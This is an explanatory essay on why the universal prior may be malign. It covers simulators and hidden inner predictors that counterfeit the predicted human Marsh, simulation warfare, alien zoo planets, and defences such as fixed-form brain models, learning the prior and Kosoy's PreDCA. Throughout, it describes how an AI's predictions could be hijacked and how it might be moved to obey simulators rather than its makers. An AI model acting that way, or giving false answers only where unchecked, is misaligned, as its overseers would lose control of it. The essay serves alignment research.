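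They also disagreed about which program would win once the true physics was gone. The critic expected the search to find an efficient induction algorithm with a better prior, which would act as a predictor inside the predictor. The defender thought that running a program through a general predictor would almost never be the shortest way to write that program. This is true if both predictors use the same prior. But if the direct description takes L bits, the inner predictor takes I bits, and the same facts take only L′ bits under its better prior, then the inner predictor wins whenever I + L′ < L. For a brain model of 10^14 bits, a prior that saves 1% saves 10^12 bits, so even a very elaborate inner predictor could win if it took fewer bits than that.

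Such a predictor may have goals of its own. The error bound the defender relied on does not rule out a predictor that makes false predictions only where nobody checks them, as with Marsh's year of thought. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds could rule out such predictors.

### A brain of a fixed form

A stricter limit admits only models of one fixed form. The makers write down equations for a neuron, a wiring plan taken from the scan, a simple body and a room, and leave open only certain numbers, such as the strengths of 10^14 synapses. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu lists programs that predict what a human types next. The first simulates the human and their local surroundings, and the fixed form admits only programs of that kind.

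This restriction suits Christiano's pointer but not QACI, because QACI has to change a file in the physical world. The allowed models contain no universe and no address, so simulators, distant duplicates and the AI's own copies cannot compete as locations. An attacker would have to tamper with the scan before the makers use it, or find values for the open numbers that produce a counterfeit.

How much room there is depends on whether a model can use the same number more than once. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies one small filter to every part of its input, so a few numbers can describe a very large computation. Jessica Taylor observes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that large enough networks of this kind can simulate the Game of Life, and so share the universal prior's problem. Running a billion cells for a billion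 steps takes 10^18 updates. A network with shared weights stores the update rule once, while a network without them needs at least 10^18 correctly set numbers.

This is why Christiano thinks networks without shared weights are probably benign. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* makes the related point that a function with a small program may have no small circuit, because the program can run for a long time.

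But Marsh's own brain reuses its synapses from one moment to the next. At 100 updates a second, a year takes 3.2 billion updates, and a network without weight sharing would need a separate set of 10^14 synapse strengths for each one. The record contains no information about the sets for the hypothetical year, so they would keep whatever random values the prior gave them, and the answer would be noise. To extend its simulation of Marsh from the recorded morning to the year of thought, the model has to share weights across time. Christiano acknowledged in *Open question* that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly prefer simplicity, and gave weight sharing as his example.

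Networks that reuse their weights over time can imitate a general computer with limited memory, so a fixed form does not by itself exclude a hidden agent. The protection has to come from how few settings would produce one. *From SLT to AIT* extends its error bound to models of this type by replacing K(q) with

log₂(V / V_q),

where V is the volume of all allowed settings and V_q is the volume of those that behave almost exactly like q on every possible input. Suppose that the scan leaves some synapses undetermined, and that a counterfeit needs a million of them to be in one particular position out of two. If every setting has equal weight, the counterfeit starts a million bits behind models that have no such requirement.

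That advantage disappears if the makers also favour settings with short descriptions. A short program might generate the pattern of a million synapses, and the counterfeit would then be penalised only for the length of that program. The open numbers should therefore have independent, evenly spread priors, even though this gives up a preference for simplicity that is useful elsewhere.

### A hormone that the model leaves out

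Suppose the makers' equations omit a hormone whose level changes when Marsh lives indoors and works alone. After t days the change is 1 − e^(−t/120) complete. On the day of the scan she would approve a certain plan for the AI with 70% probability, and the full change would lower this to 40%. After a year the change is 95% complete, so the real Marsh would approve with a probability of 41%. The model still gives 70%, and the likelier answer has switched from no to yes. (All these figures are illustrative.)

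The fault would be almost undetectable in the record. Even if the change had begun at the start of a four-hour recording, it would be only 0.14% complete by the end and would have moved her probability by about 0.0004. A thousand recorded judgements would give less than a thousandth of a bit of evidence against the model. Averaging over the admitted models does not help, because they all lack the hormone. A program that computed physics and found Marsh would have included the hormone automatically.

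The makers could reject any model that fits the record worse than some absolute standard. This would exclude a model without a visual system, but not this one. They could also add several slow variables of unknown strength. The record would not determine those variables, and the models would give different predictions for the year, which would at least show the makers that the data do not determine her answer.

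A better check is to test the form on other people. The makers could scan volunteers, have them spend a year in similar rooms, and compare their judgements with the models' predictions. If the hormone affected the volunteers as it affects Marsh, each judgement at the end of the year would give about a quarter of a bit of evidence against the model, so a hundred judgements would give about 25 bits. Nobody can test the universal prior's account of Marsh this way, because it can't be computed. But a year-long trial would provide little evidence about a reflection meant to last for centuries.

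### Accounts that people can inspect

The strictest limit admits only hypotheses that people have examined and found credible. Reading every bit of a program would not be enough, because simulators appear only when their universe's program runs.

In 2020 Christiano proposed having people judge hypotheses written in ordinary language, a method known as learning the prior. He had argued that a system with a poor prior may come to rely on agents inside it that reason with a better one. He therefore wanted to give the system a good prior from the start, so that no such agent could outperform it. The method searches for a text Z that maximises

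log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Here people judge how plausible Z is before they see the data, and how probable each outcome y would be in situation x if Z were true. A neural network learns to imitate their judgements about outcomes, because there are too many cases for people to assess. For Marsh, Z might describe her temper, her loyalties and how she weighs evidence. Each x would be a recorded situation, and each y would be what she did in it.

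The hypothesis that simulators forged Marsh's record would have to be stated explicitly in its text, so the inspectors could bar it or give it odds of one in a billion, a penalty of about 30 bits. It would no longer benefit from the brevity of the simulators' physics, which is the source of its advantage under the universal prior. However, inspectors who believe that most people like Marsh live in simulations might be more lenient.

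Z is too long for a person to read. Printed as plain text, 10^14 bits would fill about four billion pages, which would take some 7,900 years to read at one page a minute without a break. Christiano proposed having a second model produce Z piece by piece. People would judge the pieces with help from AI systems, which would split hard questions into easier ones or argue opposite sides. But harmless pieces can be harmful in combination. One passage might describe Marsh as always accepting a certain style of proof, and another, thousands of pages away, might contain a proof in that style that she should obey the simulators.

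The imitating network can also fail too rarely for checks to detect. If it gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 cases, it has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random checks and a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in the next 10,000 uses. A comment beneath *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later and often critical overview, discusses what safety would then depend on. The overview itself describes a possible method that makes the model act only on knowledge people can interpret, which would need a solution to a separate open problem.

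If the inspectors don't believe the truth about Marsh, they will exclude it. Suppose a year of thought would turn her against a principle she has defended all her life. The inspectors, who are her colleagues, find this incredible and reject every account that implies it. The formula then returns a Marsh who always defends the principle, as her colleagues expect, and this account also fits her recorded morning. This seems worse than the missing hormone, because the long reflection was supposed to reach conclusions that nobody expected.

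### A second route in the ledger

| Limit | Effect on counterfeits | Effect on the real Marsh | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length and running time | Bars them only if the makers hit a narrow range | Bars her if the limit is too low | 0 bits |
| Fixed form of brain | Leaves them about a million bits behind (illustrative) | Replaces her with a model that may omit something | A separate route |
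| Human inspection | About 30 bits against openly stated forgeries (illustrative), unknown for hidden ones | Replaces her with an account that people find credible | 0 bits until someone solves the problem of size |

The leads in the main ledger stay at −30, −10 and +10 bits. The fixed form cannot add a million bits to them, because it also excludes the program that computes our universe and finds Marsh, so the makers have to choose between the two routes.

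The real Marsh holds nearly all the weight in two of the three starting cases and almost none in the third. If the cases are equally likely, the fixed form is the better choice when it has more than about a 67% chance of giving her actual answer. The makers might accept a somewhat lower chance, because an omission is an error nobody designed, while a counterfeit's author picks the answer that best serves the author.

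## Telling the predictor that someone is running it

A model of fixed form keeps simulators out of the competition, but it also replaces the real Marsh with an approximation. The makers could instead keep her in the competition and remove the simulators' advantage. This advantage, called the anthropic update, is the number of bits that simulators save by knowing what her data are for. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth notes that Solomonoff induction has no bias towards worlds in which an agent computes it, although anything that makes predictions about our universe is itself part of that universe.

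Naturalized induction is prediction by a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world. Taylor suggests in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that someone might invent a version of the universal prior that works this way and so makes the anthropic update itself.

### The cost of a bridge rule

A bridge rule is the part of a hypothesis that locates the data in a universe and translates them into bits. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that the laws of physics may be simple and elegant but the translation is "something monstrous". Marsh's bridge rule takes up part of her 600 bits.

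*Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI*, an essay about a theoretical agent that plans with the universal prior, explains how simulators avoid most of this added program length. They work out Marsh's bridge rule while their universe runs, so the rule adds to their program's running time instead of its length, whereas the honest program has to state it. An honest program could also avoid stating the rule by including an agent that wants only to predict Marsh's disk accurately. According to the essay, this would likely take more bits, because laws that eventually produce some agents with a motive to interfere are probably easier to specify than an agent with exactly that harmless goal.

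Bridge rules also let a hypothesis include strange exceptions with only a few extra bits. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black. The AI could adopt the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all the pixels are black. This is absurd as physics, but it adds only a few bits because the event is easy to describe in terms of the camera's output. A pointer that models Marsh's inputs and outputs has the same weakness, because a few extra bits could add the exception that she approves of everything once a computer with unlimited power appears in front of her.

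Kosoy wants hypotheses to describe the universe from outside. The agent then searches that universe for places where its own source code runs. The hypothesis predicts the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the agent can ignore the hypothesis. A hypothesis that makes an exception for one camera needs a longer program, because the program has to pick out that camera from everything else in the universe.

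### Giving the code away

In a comment on Taylor's essay, Kosoy proposed an indirect way to get this effect. Hypotheses could refer to the agent's source code without becoming much longer, so a program could search for where the code exists instead of spelling out a long address. Designers might also supply models of physics, or even the agent's bridge rules, in the same way. Kosoy aimed only to bring the correct hypothesis into the same range of probability as the malicious ones.

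For Marsh, the code has to be the AI's, because nobody can run the formula. A program for the real Marsh would compute our universe, find the AI's launch, and go from there to the launch marker, which lies on her disk right after the question file. But the AI's goal contains her scan and her random file, so its code does too, and the makers have to remove both from the free text. Otherwise an extremely short program could reproduce the data by copying them from that text, without computing a universe or Marsh.

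The free code helps both sides, though not equally. Suppose it contains S bits of information about the purpose of the data, namely that a decision-maker is giving them to a predictor of this kind, and x bits of other detail about the AI. The real hypothesis saves S + x bits. Simulators have already taken the purpose into account in choosing their targets, so the counterfeit saves only x. The detail cancels, and Marsh's net gain is S:

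lead of the counterfeit = (S − C) − S = −C.

The table leaves out x, which shortens both descriptions equally, and includes the 10 bits from the charge for computation in both leads.

| Starting case | Bits saved (S) | Real Marsh, before and after | Counterfeit | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 80 | 600 → 520 | 620 | −30 | −110 |
| Level | 100 | 600 → 500 | 600 | −10 | −110 |
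| Ahead | 120 | 600 → 480 | 580 | +10 | −110 |

All three cases end at the same figure because they differed only in S. The counterfeit still needs 100 bits to specify the simulators, and the real hypothesis needs no corresponding bits.

Full cancellation requires the free text to cover every part of S. Finding the code covers the bits that simulators save by aiming at decision-makers, but not the 20 to 30 bits that Xu attributes to a favourable universal computer. Free models of physics might cover those, but physicists have no complete theory to supply, so the program would still have to specify corrections. If 30 bits remained uncovered, the leads would be −80.

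It is also hard to say what counts as running code. A disk that stores a program isn't running it, and the same program can run on many kinds of machine. *Does SI disfavor computationalism?*, an essay about consciousness, calls this an unsolved technical problem, because nobody has a rule for telling whether a physical process carries out a given computation. The essay reports a strong intuition that a simple rule exists, but allows that it may not be computable, in which case no program could contain it. According to a comment beneath the essay, every physical system carries out an astronomical number of computations. A rule that accepted all of them might count a cloud of dust as running the AI's code, and then the free code would not narrow the search at all. A strict rule that took 80 bits to write would bring the leads back to −30, unless the makers supplied the rule for free as well.

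### Predictors built by someone else

Simulators can respond by running the code themselves, which Taylor calls simulation warfare. Alien civilisations guess what data people elsewhere might give to a naturalized predictor. They build such predictors and feed them the guessed data, followed by bits, such as a manipulative message, that would let the aliens take over if those people received them as a prediction. If the aliens guess well, they run most of the predictors that ever receive the data. Under reasonable ways of counting, the people's own predictor then gives most of its weight to the bits the aliens chose.

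The repair therefore changes what simulators compete for. Under the universal prior they look for the few places in each universe with short addresses, but under naturalized induction they try to run as many predictors as possible. Suppose that three civilisations run 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 predictors on Marsh's data, and that every predictor counts equally. The largest civilisation has 90% of the weight, and the real Marsh has one part in 111,001. Rivalry among the simulators does not return any weight to her. If the second civilisation expands to a million predictors, it takes the lead with 91%, and her share falls to one part in 1,101,001.

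*Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI* considers an objection to attacks of this kind. There are only so many simple universes, and their inhabitants have to divide their efforts among a far larger number of complicated targets. A commenter who found this convincing wrote that there are "too many pigeons and not enough holes". The essay answers that simulators can use the anthropic update to decide where to concentrate. Another commenter suggested that attackers could serve many targets at once by watching for an input, inferring which universe it came from, and tailoring their reply to that universe. The free code could be such an input. A hypothesis could write it at a conspicuous spot in the simulators' universe, where they would read it and learn the AI's design. A counterfeit could collect the x bits of detail this way.

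The charge for computation limits how much simulators in other universes can gain from extra copies. If every copy counts equally, N copies gain log₂ N bits, but the simulators' program has to run long enough to compute them all. In the ledger, simulators use one part in 1,024 of their computing on an exact copy of our history, and they lose 10 bits to the charge. If they used all of it on such copies, they would have 1,024 of them and regain the 10 bits. A universe that runs longer has room for more copies, but the charge for the extra time cancels the gain. The leads would therefore rise from −110 to −100 and no further.

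Copying only Earth takes fewer resources. If the structured records don't show that the sky is missing, simulators gain the 91 bits of the earlier shortcut, and their leads rise to −9. That is still much better for Marsh than the leads of +71, +91 and +111 she would face without the repair.

### Real planets as copies

The makers might try to exclude simulations altogether. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a running collection of notes, Kosoy suggests that knowledge about potential simulators could in principle help designers build an "atheist prior", which gives simulation hypotheses no weight. Kosoy adds that this might be very difficult in practice.

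Even a perfect test for simulations would not detect the zoos in Taylor's essay, which are real planets that aliens build to resemble Earth. On such a planet, a living copy of Marsh keeps a file on a physical disk. When QACI's formula inserts a question into that file and computes forward, hidden nanobots alter her answer. Earlier defences cover builders in our own universe, but not builders in another universe with enough room and computing power to reproduce our history.

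Taylor considers giving each predictor a weight according to how much of the universe its decisions affect. A natural Earth might go on to shape many galaxies, while the builders of a zoo need not let it affect anything beyond its own surroundings. Take one real Earth with influence I_R and N copies with influence I_Z each, and suppose that they are otherwise equally probable. Then

share of the real Earth = I_R / (I_R + N × I_Z).

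If there are a million copies and each has as much influence as the real Earth, the real Earth has about one millionth of the weight, which puts the copies 20 bits ahead. The real Earth would need a million times the influence of each copy to have half the weight, and 99 million times to have 99%. If decisions on the real Earth affect a billion stars and decisions on each copy affect one, the real Earth has 99.9% of the weight.

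With these figures, the measure of influence could overrate every copy by a factor of 1,000 before the copies held half the weight. But the builders can study the measure, and if it counts stars, they can put each zoo within reach of 100,000 burnt-out stars that nobody wants. The copies then have a combined influence of 100 billion stars, and the real Earth's share falls to 1%.

If the measure accounted for which stars are worthless, the builders would have to give up regions as valuable as those they hoped to gain by this attack. But the makers would need to know which regions are valuable, for example which ones humans could live in, before the predictor had learned anything. Taylor was pessimistic about solving this and reported that Christiano was too.

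The makers also have to decide whether a million copies count a million times. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to show how the answer to such a question depends on how someone values a repeated experience. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. If she bets money on heads every time she wakes, she breaks even at odds that correspond to a probability of 1/3, because she loses twice after tails. If she bets for a piece of chocolate instead, and thinks that eating it twice and forgetting is no better than eating it once, the probability rises to 38%.

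Copies of Marsh raise the same question. If identical copies count as one, and influence is equal, the real Earth keeps half the weight even if there are a million copies. The builders could get around that rule by making each copy slightly different.

### A goal that would do the weighting

Kosoy replied to Taylor that nobody has to write down a measure of importance. An agent that judges actions by their consequences, and has the right utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is), does the weighting by itself. Suppose such an agent puts the chance that it is on the real Earth at one in a million. Acting well there would gain a billion units of value, while pleasing the builders on a copy would gain one unit. The expected gain is 1,000 units from acting for the real Earth and about one unit from pleasing the builders, so the agent acts for the real Earth although it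 is almost certainly on a copy.

Matolcsi reasons in a similar way about personal decisions. In the 2024 essay, Matolcsi gives a decent chance to seeing a message of thanks in the sky from simulators, but would turn down a $100 bet on it, since money is worthless to someone the simulators are about to switch off. Matolcsi goes further in the 2026 essay, declining to give probabilities for such questions at all and asking instead which bet or action is at stake.

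Marsh's AI cannot reason this way, because it has no utility function until the formula supplies one. Kosoy raised this difficulty in the same comment. An AI might learn the right utility function by watching a human teacher (inverse reinforcement learning), but aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt what it learns. Someone agreed in a reply that the method only moves the problem to another level.

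Trying each candidate's values in turn does not help. By Marsh's values, decisions on the real Earth matter most, so weighting by those values favours her. The author of a counterfeit may care only about their own universe, so weighting by the forged values favours the counterfeit. The makers would need a neutral standard of importance to choose between the two, which brings back Taylor's problem.

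### Refusing to be influenced

The idea that an AI might refuse on principle to be swayed comes from a dispute in the comments under Wyeth's 2025 post. The commenter who proposed it held that malign priors are a problem of decision theory more than of belief, since simulators gain nothing by targeting an agent that would ignore them. Let q be the real world, q_M the world in which simulators M produce the agent's observations O, and L the assumption that the agent takes no account of M. The commenter's claim was that

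p(q_M | O, L) = 0 < p(q | O, L).

L is a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what a fixed procedure would do. Here the procedure is the agent's own way of deciding. The commenter conceded that nobody has formalized the idea.

The opponent had objected that deciding what to ignore already requires beliefs, and then added an example. Suppose the agent's world model, which the agent cannot inspect, suddenly predicts that most available actions lead to disaster. The agent cannot tell whether simulators caused the prediction or the danger is real, so it is unclear what ignoring the simulators would mean.

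The opponent's argument is stronger. For the counterfeits' weight to be zero, every simulator must also correctly predict that the agent will refuse. If one civilisation in a thousand misjudged the agent and tried anyway, the counterfeits would lose only 10 bits.

Another exchange was about causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an action only by the effects it causes. Wyeth argued that such an agent pays attention only to the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken prior. A commenter asked what happens if 99.9% of the agent's copies are in simulations that reward obedience. Obeying then has a 99.9% chance of causing a reward, so under causal decision theory the agent should obey if the reward is worth more than 1/999 of what it would lose by obeying in the real world.

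Wyeth answered that the agent would learn something when a promised reward failed to arrive, although a threat can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the threat was empty. The commenter pointed out that by then the agent might have handed over power for good. The commenter later agreed that this probably won't happen in practice, because a real superintelligence won't be a simple reasoner with a prior it can never revise.

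Marsh's formula has a prior that nothing can revise, and no reward or punishment will ever test it. Kosoy writes that people who study potential simulators would need to commit in advance not to accept blackmail from them. For Marsh's formula, that commitment would have to be built in before launch, and the makers would need a formal test that separates the simulators' hypotheses from the real one.

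The ledger therefore includes no bits for decision theory or importance weighting. Free code could put the counterfeits 100 bits behind, even after they had made all the copies they could, but the makers cannot use it without a formal rule for recognising where code runs. Until they have one, the leads stay at −30, −10 and +10 bits.

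## Discarding hypotheses in which the AI has the wrong makers

Free code doesn't help the makers without a formal rule for recognising where a program runs. Kosoy and Appel proposed such a rule in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), as part of a wider theory of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Kosoy then used the theory to design a stricter defence. For each hypothesis, the AI works out who could have prevented the AI from existing. If simulators are among them, the AI discards the hypothesis, however much weight it has.

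### Why a different prior does not stop the attack

Researchers call a reasoner Cartesian if it treats itself as separate from the world and frames every hypothesis in terms of what it will observe and do. Kosoy argues that any Cartesian reasoner is vulnerable to the attack if it prefers simple explanations and can work out which simple universes contain simulators and what those simulators want. She calls the study of such universes metacosmology.

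She makes the point with a fable. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, which are simple and contain no sign of simulators. But the laws don't explain why it is the summoned saviour and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. The existence of simulators would explain this, because they have every reason to copy the viewpoint of whoever makes the important decisions. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and tries to please the simulators.

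Nothing in the fable depends on the universal prior. Kosoy expects the same problem with speed priors and neural networks, since they also favour simple explanations. On AXRP she suggested that simulators might save a hundred bits on bridge rules, which is about the size of the anthropic update in the ledger's level case. An AI too weak to do metacosmology would be safe only until someone improved it.

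One critic replied that no cosmological argument would persuade a normal person to stab a relative. An AI could similarly be built to stop and ask for help whenever abstract reasoning conflicts with its ordinary motives. Kosoy answered that an AI that stops at every slight conflict will never act. If it instead ignores hypotheses below some level of probability, it may ignore the true one. In the ledger's worst case, the real Marsh has 0.1% of the weight, so an AI that ignored everything below 1% would discard her and keep the counterfeits.

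A Cartesian AI might also discover the better way of reasoning on its own, by adopting a hypothesis that is itself an agent and reasons without a privileged viewpoint. Kosoy thinks this is possible for some designs but doubts it would be safe, because the agent inside the hypothesis would have its own goals.

### Which programs a universe runs

An ordinary hypothesis assigns one probability to each outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no judgement about which is more likely, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows.

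In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis covers the physical world and computation together. Let φ be a complete physical history of the universe, and let γ be a list of what every program outputs. The agent doesn't know the correct list in advance, so it has to consider many that contain mistakes. The bridge transform adds a third item to such a hypothesis, α, the set of lists that the physical history doesn't rule out.

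Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates α with the product 7 × 9. If every list in α contains the answer 63, something in the universe, perhaps a calculator or a grid of objects, has computed the product. If α contains one list with 16 and another with 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so the computation does not run.

For a single definite case (γ, α, φ), the transform imposes two conditions:

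1. γ belongs to α.
2. For every other list γ′ in α, the original hypothesis also allows γ′ together with the same φ.

A simple example is a universe with one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one screen. If the screen displays the output and shows 0, α cannot be {0, 1}, because the hypothesis does not allow an output of 1 with a 0 on the screen. So α is {0}, and the program runs. If the screen stays blank whatever the output would be, α can be {0, 1}, which means that the program may not be running. In general, a program runs if a different output would have made the physical world different. If the two possible worlds overlap only in part, the program runs with some probability.

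The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the screen is blank and the hypothesis gives each output a probability of exactly 50%. The general form of the second condition allows moving all the probability onto output 1, but the hypothesis gives that output only 50%. The set {0, 1} therefore fails, and the program counts as running even though nobody ran it. Kosoy says that if the theory used single distributions, more or less every program would always count as running.

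An AI locates itself by applying the test to its own code. If its camera shows a red room, and the world would differ depending on how the code responds to that image, then the universe runs the AI with that image as input. The test needs no bridge rule, so simulators gain nothing by writing their forgery in a conspicuous place.

They also gain nothing from identical copies. Kosoy denies that the number of copies means anything, since a universe either runs the AI on a certain history or doesn't. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say how many there are if the servers stand side by side, or if one machine computes every byte twice to catch errors. Starting the AI halfway through with invented memories doesn't work either, because the AI takes responsibility for its action on a history only if the universe also ran it on every earlier part of that history.

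### Finding the precursors

Kosoy named her defence PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Let G be the AI and H some other agent. H is a precursor of G under a hypothesis if there is a policy H could have followed under which G's code would never have run.

By this definition, anyone who could have unplugged the computer in time is a precursor. The definition excludes any agent that exists only because of what the AI did, so the AI cannot manufacture a precursor after its launch. This achieves much of what Leake's ordering rule does, without using dates.

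To apply the definition, the AI needs to recognise agents among all the programs a universe runs. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a measure for this, which looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that make sense of a program's behaviour. An interpretation scores higher if the program pursues the goal well, and lower the longer the goal and beliefs are. Suppose, for illustration, that no program shorter than 5,000 bits achieves a certain goal as well as Marsh does, and that the goal and her beliefs take 1,000 bits to state. That interpretation scores 4,000. An interpretation in which her goal is to do exactly what she does scores about zero, because that goal is as long as a description of her behaviour.

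The AI next sorts the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant ones. Humans should be classified as benign, and animals and earlier AI systems in the AI's real past as irrelevant. Most malign simulation hypotheses, measured by weight, should contain at least one precursor classified as malign. Kosoy suggests basing the classification on intelligence and computing power, together with a rough model of the human brain and whatever people know about other AI systems. The AI then discards every hypothesis with a malign precursor.

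### Picking out the user

The remaining hypotheses contain many humans who could have stopped the AI, including some who died long ago. Kosoy's method for finding the user among them relies on cause and effect. Kosoy imagines that the AI takes a random action, and measures how many bits an agent's later observations reveal about that action, a quantity called mutual information. The same test in the other direction shows how much of the agent's behaviour reaches the AI.

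Suppose that Marsh, instead of going home, sits at the AI's terminal. The AI displays a random 20-bit code. She sees all 20 bits at once, and her typed reply reaches the AI two seconds later. A technician next door hears her read out half of the code, learns 10 bits, and sends a message that arrives after ten minutes. Someone in another city learns nothing that day. The user is, to a first approximation, the precursor with the shortest round trip. If the time limit is loose enough to admit several people, the AI can choose the one with the most mutual information. (The figures are again illustrative.)

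The AI then infers the user's utility function and acts on it. It considers only the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants. This framework treats a person as a program that determines what she would do, even in situations that never arise. In principle, the AI can therefore still draw on Marsh's year of thought, although it has neither her scan nor her random file as a pointer.

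The method for inferring a utility function from behaviour is unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour fixes its utility function almost uniquely, but a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Human behaviour is further from ideal and can be interpreted in more ways.

### One pass with two hypotheses

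In the ledger's worst case, counterfeits outweigh the real Marsh by about 1,000 to 1. Suppose one hypothesis describes ordinary Earth and the other describes simulators who compute an exact copy of Earth and intend to interfere later.

| Agent | Where it exists | How it could have prevented the AI | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Both | By refusing to start it | Benign |
| A laboratory dog | Both | By chewing through a cable | Irrelevant |
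| An earlier AI that checked the code | Both | By reporting a fatal error | Irrelevant |
| A robot that the AI builds later | Both | It could not | Not a precursor |
| The simulators | Simulated Earth only | By not running the simulation | Malign |

The AI discards the simulated Earth because of the last row. Ordinary Earth's share then rises from 0.1% to 100%, and the AI identifies Marsh as the user and serves her. The simulators cannot avoid this result by delegating the work to a simple machine, because they could still have chosen not to build it.

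This effect is much larger than any penalty on computation can guarantee, but it depends on a correct table. If the classifier mislabeled the earlier AI as a malign agent, it would also discard the ordinary-Earth hypothesis.

### Whether Marsh and the AI would agree

Kosoy has suggested that the filter might be unnecessary. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. This theorem does not apply to Cartesian agents because their priors only look alike. Each prior is about its owner's observations, so an influential agent has more reason than an obscure one to suspect simulators.

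Physicalist agents have no such excuse. The simulators want to deceive the AI, whose camera points at Marsh, so they have to compute Marsh too. If she reasons as a physicalist, she must then give the simulation about as much credence as the AI does. Kosoy conjectures that two agents will reach similar beliefs if

1. they share a physical universe,
2. each can see what the other sees,
3. neither has a special location,
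4. they start from similar priors, and
5. perhaps, they have similar utility functions.

If this is right, every hypothesis the AI settles on will contain Marsh in the right causal position to count as its user. A counterfeit could still mislead the AI about the world, but only through a hypothesis that Marsh should also believe.

The fifth condition may make the argument circular. The AI gets Marsh's utility function by identifying her correctly, and the theorem would guarantee correct identification only if the AI already had a similar utility function. Kosoy acknowledges that this might make the result a useless tautology, but she hopes the circularity can be resolved in the AI's favour.

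*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names the idea the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture and drops the fifth condition. It still calls the conjecture informal, and the theory has no general rule for updating beliefs, so even "similar beliefs" needs a definition. Nobody has proved the conjecture since. It is also unclear whether humans are physicalist agents, or how close a human's prior is to any that designers might write down. A difference in priors matters little if the AI can learn from its mistakes, but some mistakes are irreversible.

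Agreement would change what simulators can do more than it would reduce their weight. They could no longer choose Marsh's answer, because the AI would use her utility function on the simulated Earth as well as the ordinary one. Weighting hypotheses by importance failed earlier because the AI had no trusted utility function to weight them with, and agreement would remove that obstacle. By Marsh's standards, far more depends on the ordinary Earth, so the AI could act for it even if the simulated one were much more likely. The simulators could still win without forging her wishes, by offering the AI something Marsh values enough to outweigh this.

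### Soto's objections

The researcher Martín Soto questioned whether simulators would leave the user in place. The simulators might alter the simulated world so that they meet the threshold for being a user and Marsh does not.

Kosoy replied that a simulation has to match everything the AI can see, or the AI will reject it. The simulation must therefore compute the AI and Marsh responding to each other, without adding delay. Soto pointed out that the AI is never certain about every microscopic detail, so simulators could slightly slow the signals passing through Marsh's brain by making a change too small to notice. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave her inside the threshold. With a round trip of two seconds and a limit of one minute, simulators would have to slow her replies thirtyfold, which the AI would notice.

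This seems to settle the question of delay. Kosoy was more worried that simulators might compute Marsh so roughly that she would not count as an agent. The definition of an agent might then have to include rough simulations of people. Kosoy also accepted that a clever enough simulation might make a malign agent the nearest user, which is a reason to keep the filter.

Soto's second objection concerns the procedure that updates the AI's beliefs. PreDCA looks for hostile agents inside hypotheses. But a practical AI cannot check every hypothesis by brute force, so it needs elaborate shortcuts. A hostile optimizer could form in those shortcuts without appearing in any hypothesis, and could then favour hypotheses that describe Marsh slightly wrongly in just the way that matters.

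Kosoy answered that the AI should use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, as some simpler learning methods do. She hopes that a theorem about agreement will rule out the subtly wrong versions of Marsh. Soto, who had not realised how much of the plan depends on mathematical guarantees, accepted this. When Soto argued that the variety of possible attacks makes them too hard to remove, Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where a protocol can resist a vast range of attacks even though nobody has listed them.

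The reply about updating depends on an agreement theorem that has not yet been proved. Convergence also cannot distinguish between two versions of Marsh who behave the same at the terminal and differ only after a year of solitary thought, so the theorem would have to exclude one of them some other way.

### Gaps in the definition of a precursor

Kosoy lists three weaknesses in her proposal. The first is that the definition of a precursor may have serious conceptual holes, one of which she found early on. If a hypothesis implies with certainty that Marsh starts the AI, then supposing that Marsh refuses contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to examine. Kosoy's remedy is to apply the supposition also to looser versions of the hypothesis that leave Marsh's choice open and whose descriptions are not much longer.

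The filter also seems to fail when the simulators are redundant. Suppose that two civilisations, out of each other's reach, simulate the same Earth in the same universe. If either had declined, the other would still have run the AI's code. Read literally, the definition makes neither civilisation a precursor, while Marsh, whose program runs in both simulations, remains one, so the filter would not discard the hypothesis. Testing groups of agents as well as single agents might fix this, but it would make the test more complicated.

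A related difficulty is that a hypothesis might predict what simulators would do by reasoning about them, without computing them. The simulators may then not count as running, and the AI would have no malign precursor to find. Kosoy expects any plausible physicalist hypothesis with a hostile agent in it to look like a simulation, so she would presumably deny that a hypothesis that only reasons about simulators stays short. But nobody has estimated description lengths for physicalist hypotheses.

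The classifier is the second weakness on Kosoy's list. She has no concrete plan for building one, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. It would also face opponents who can study it. Far-future humans who simulate their ancestors, for instance, would be hard to classify. The classifier might pass them as benign because they are human, but they could have any aims for the AI.

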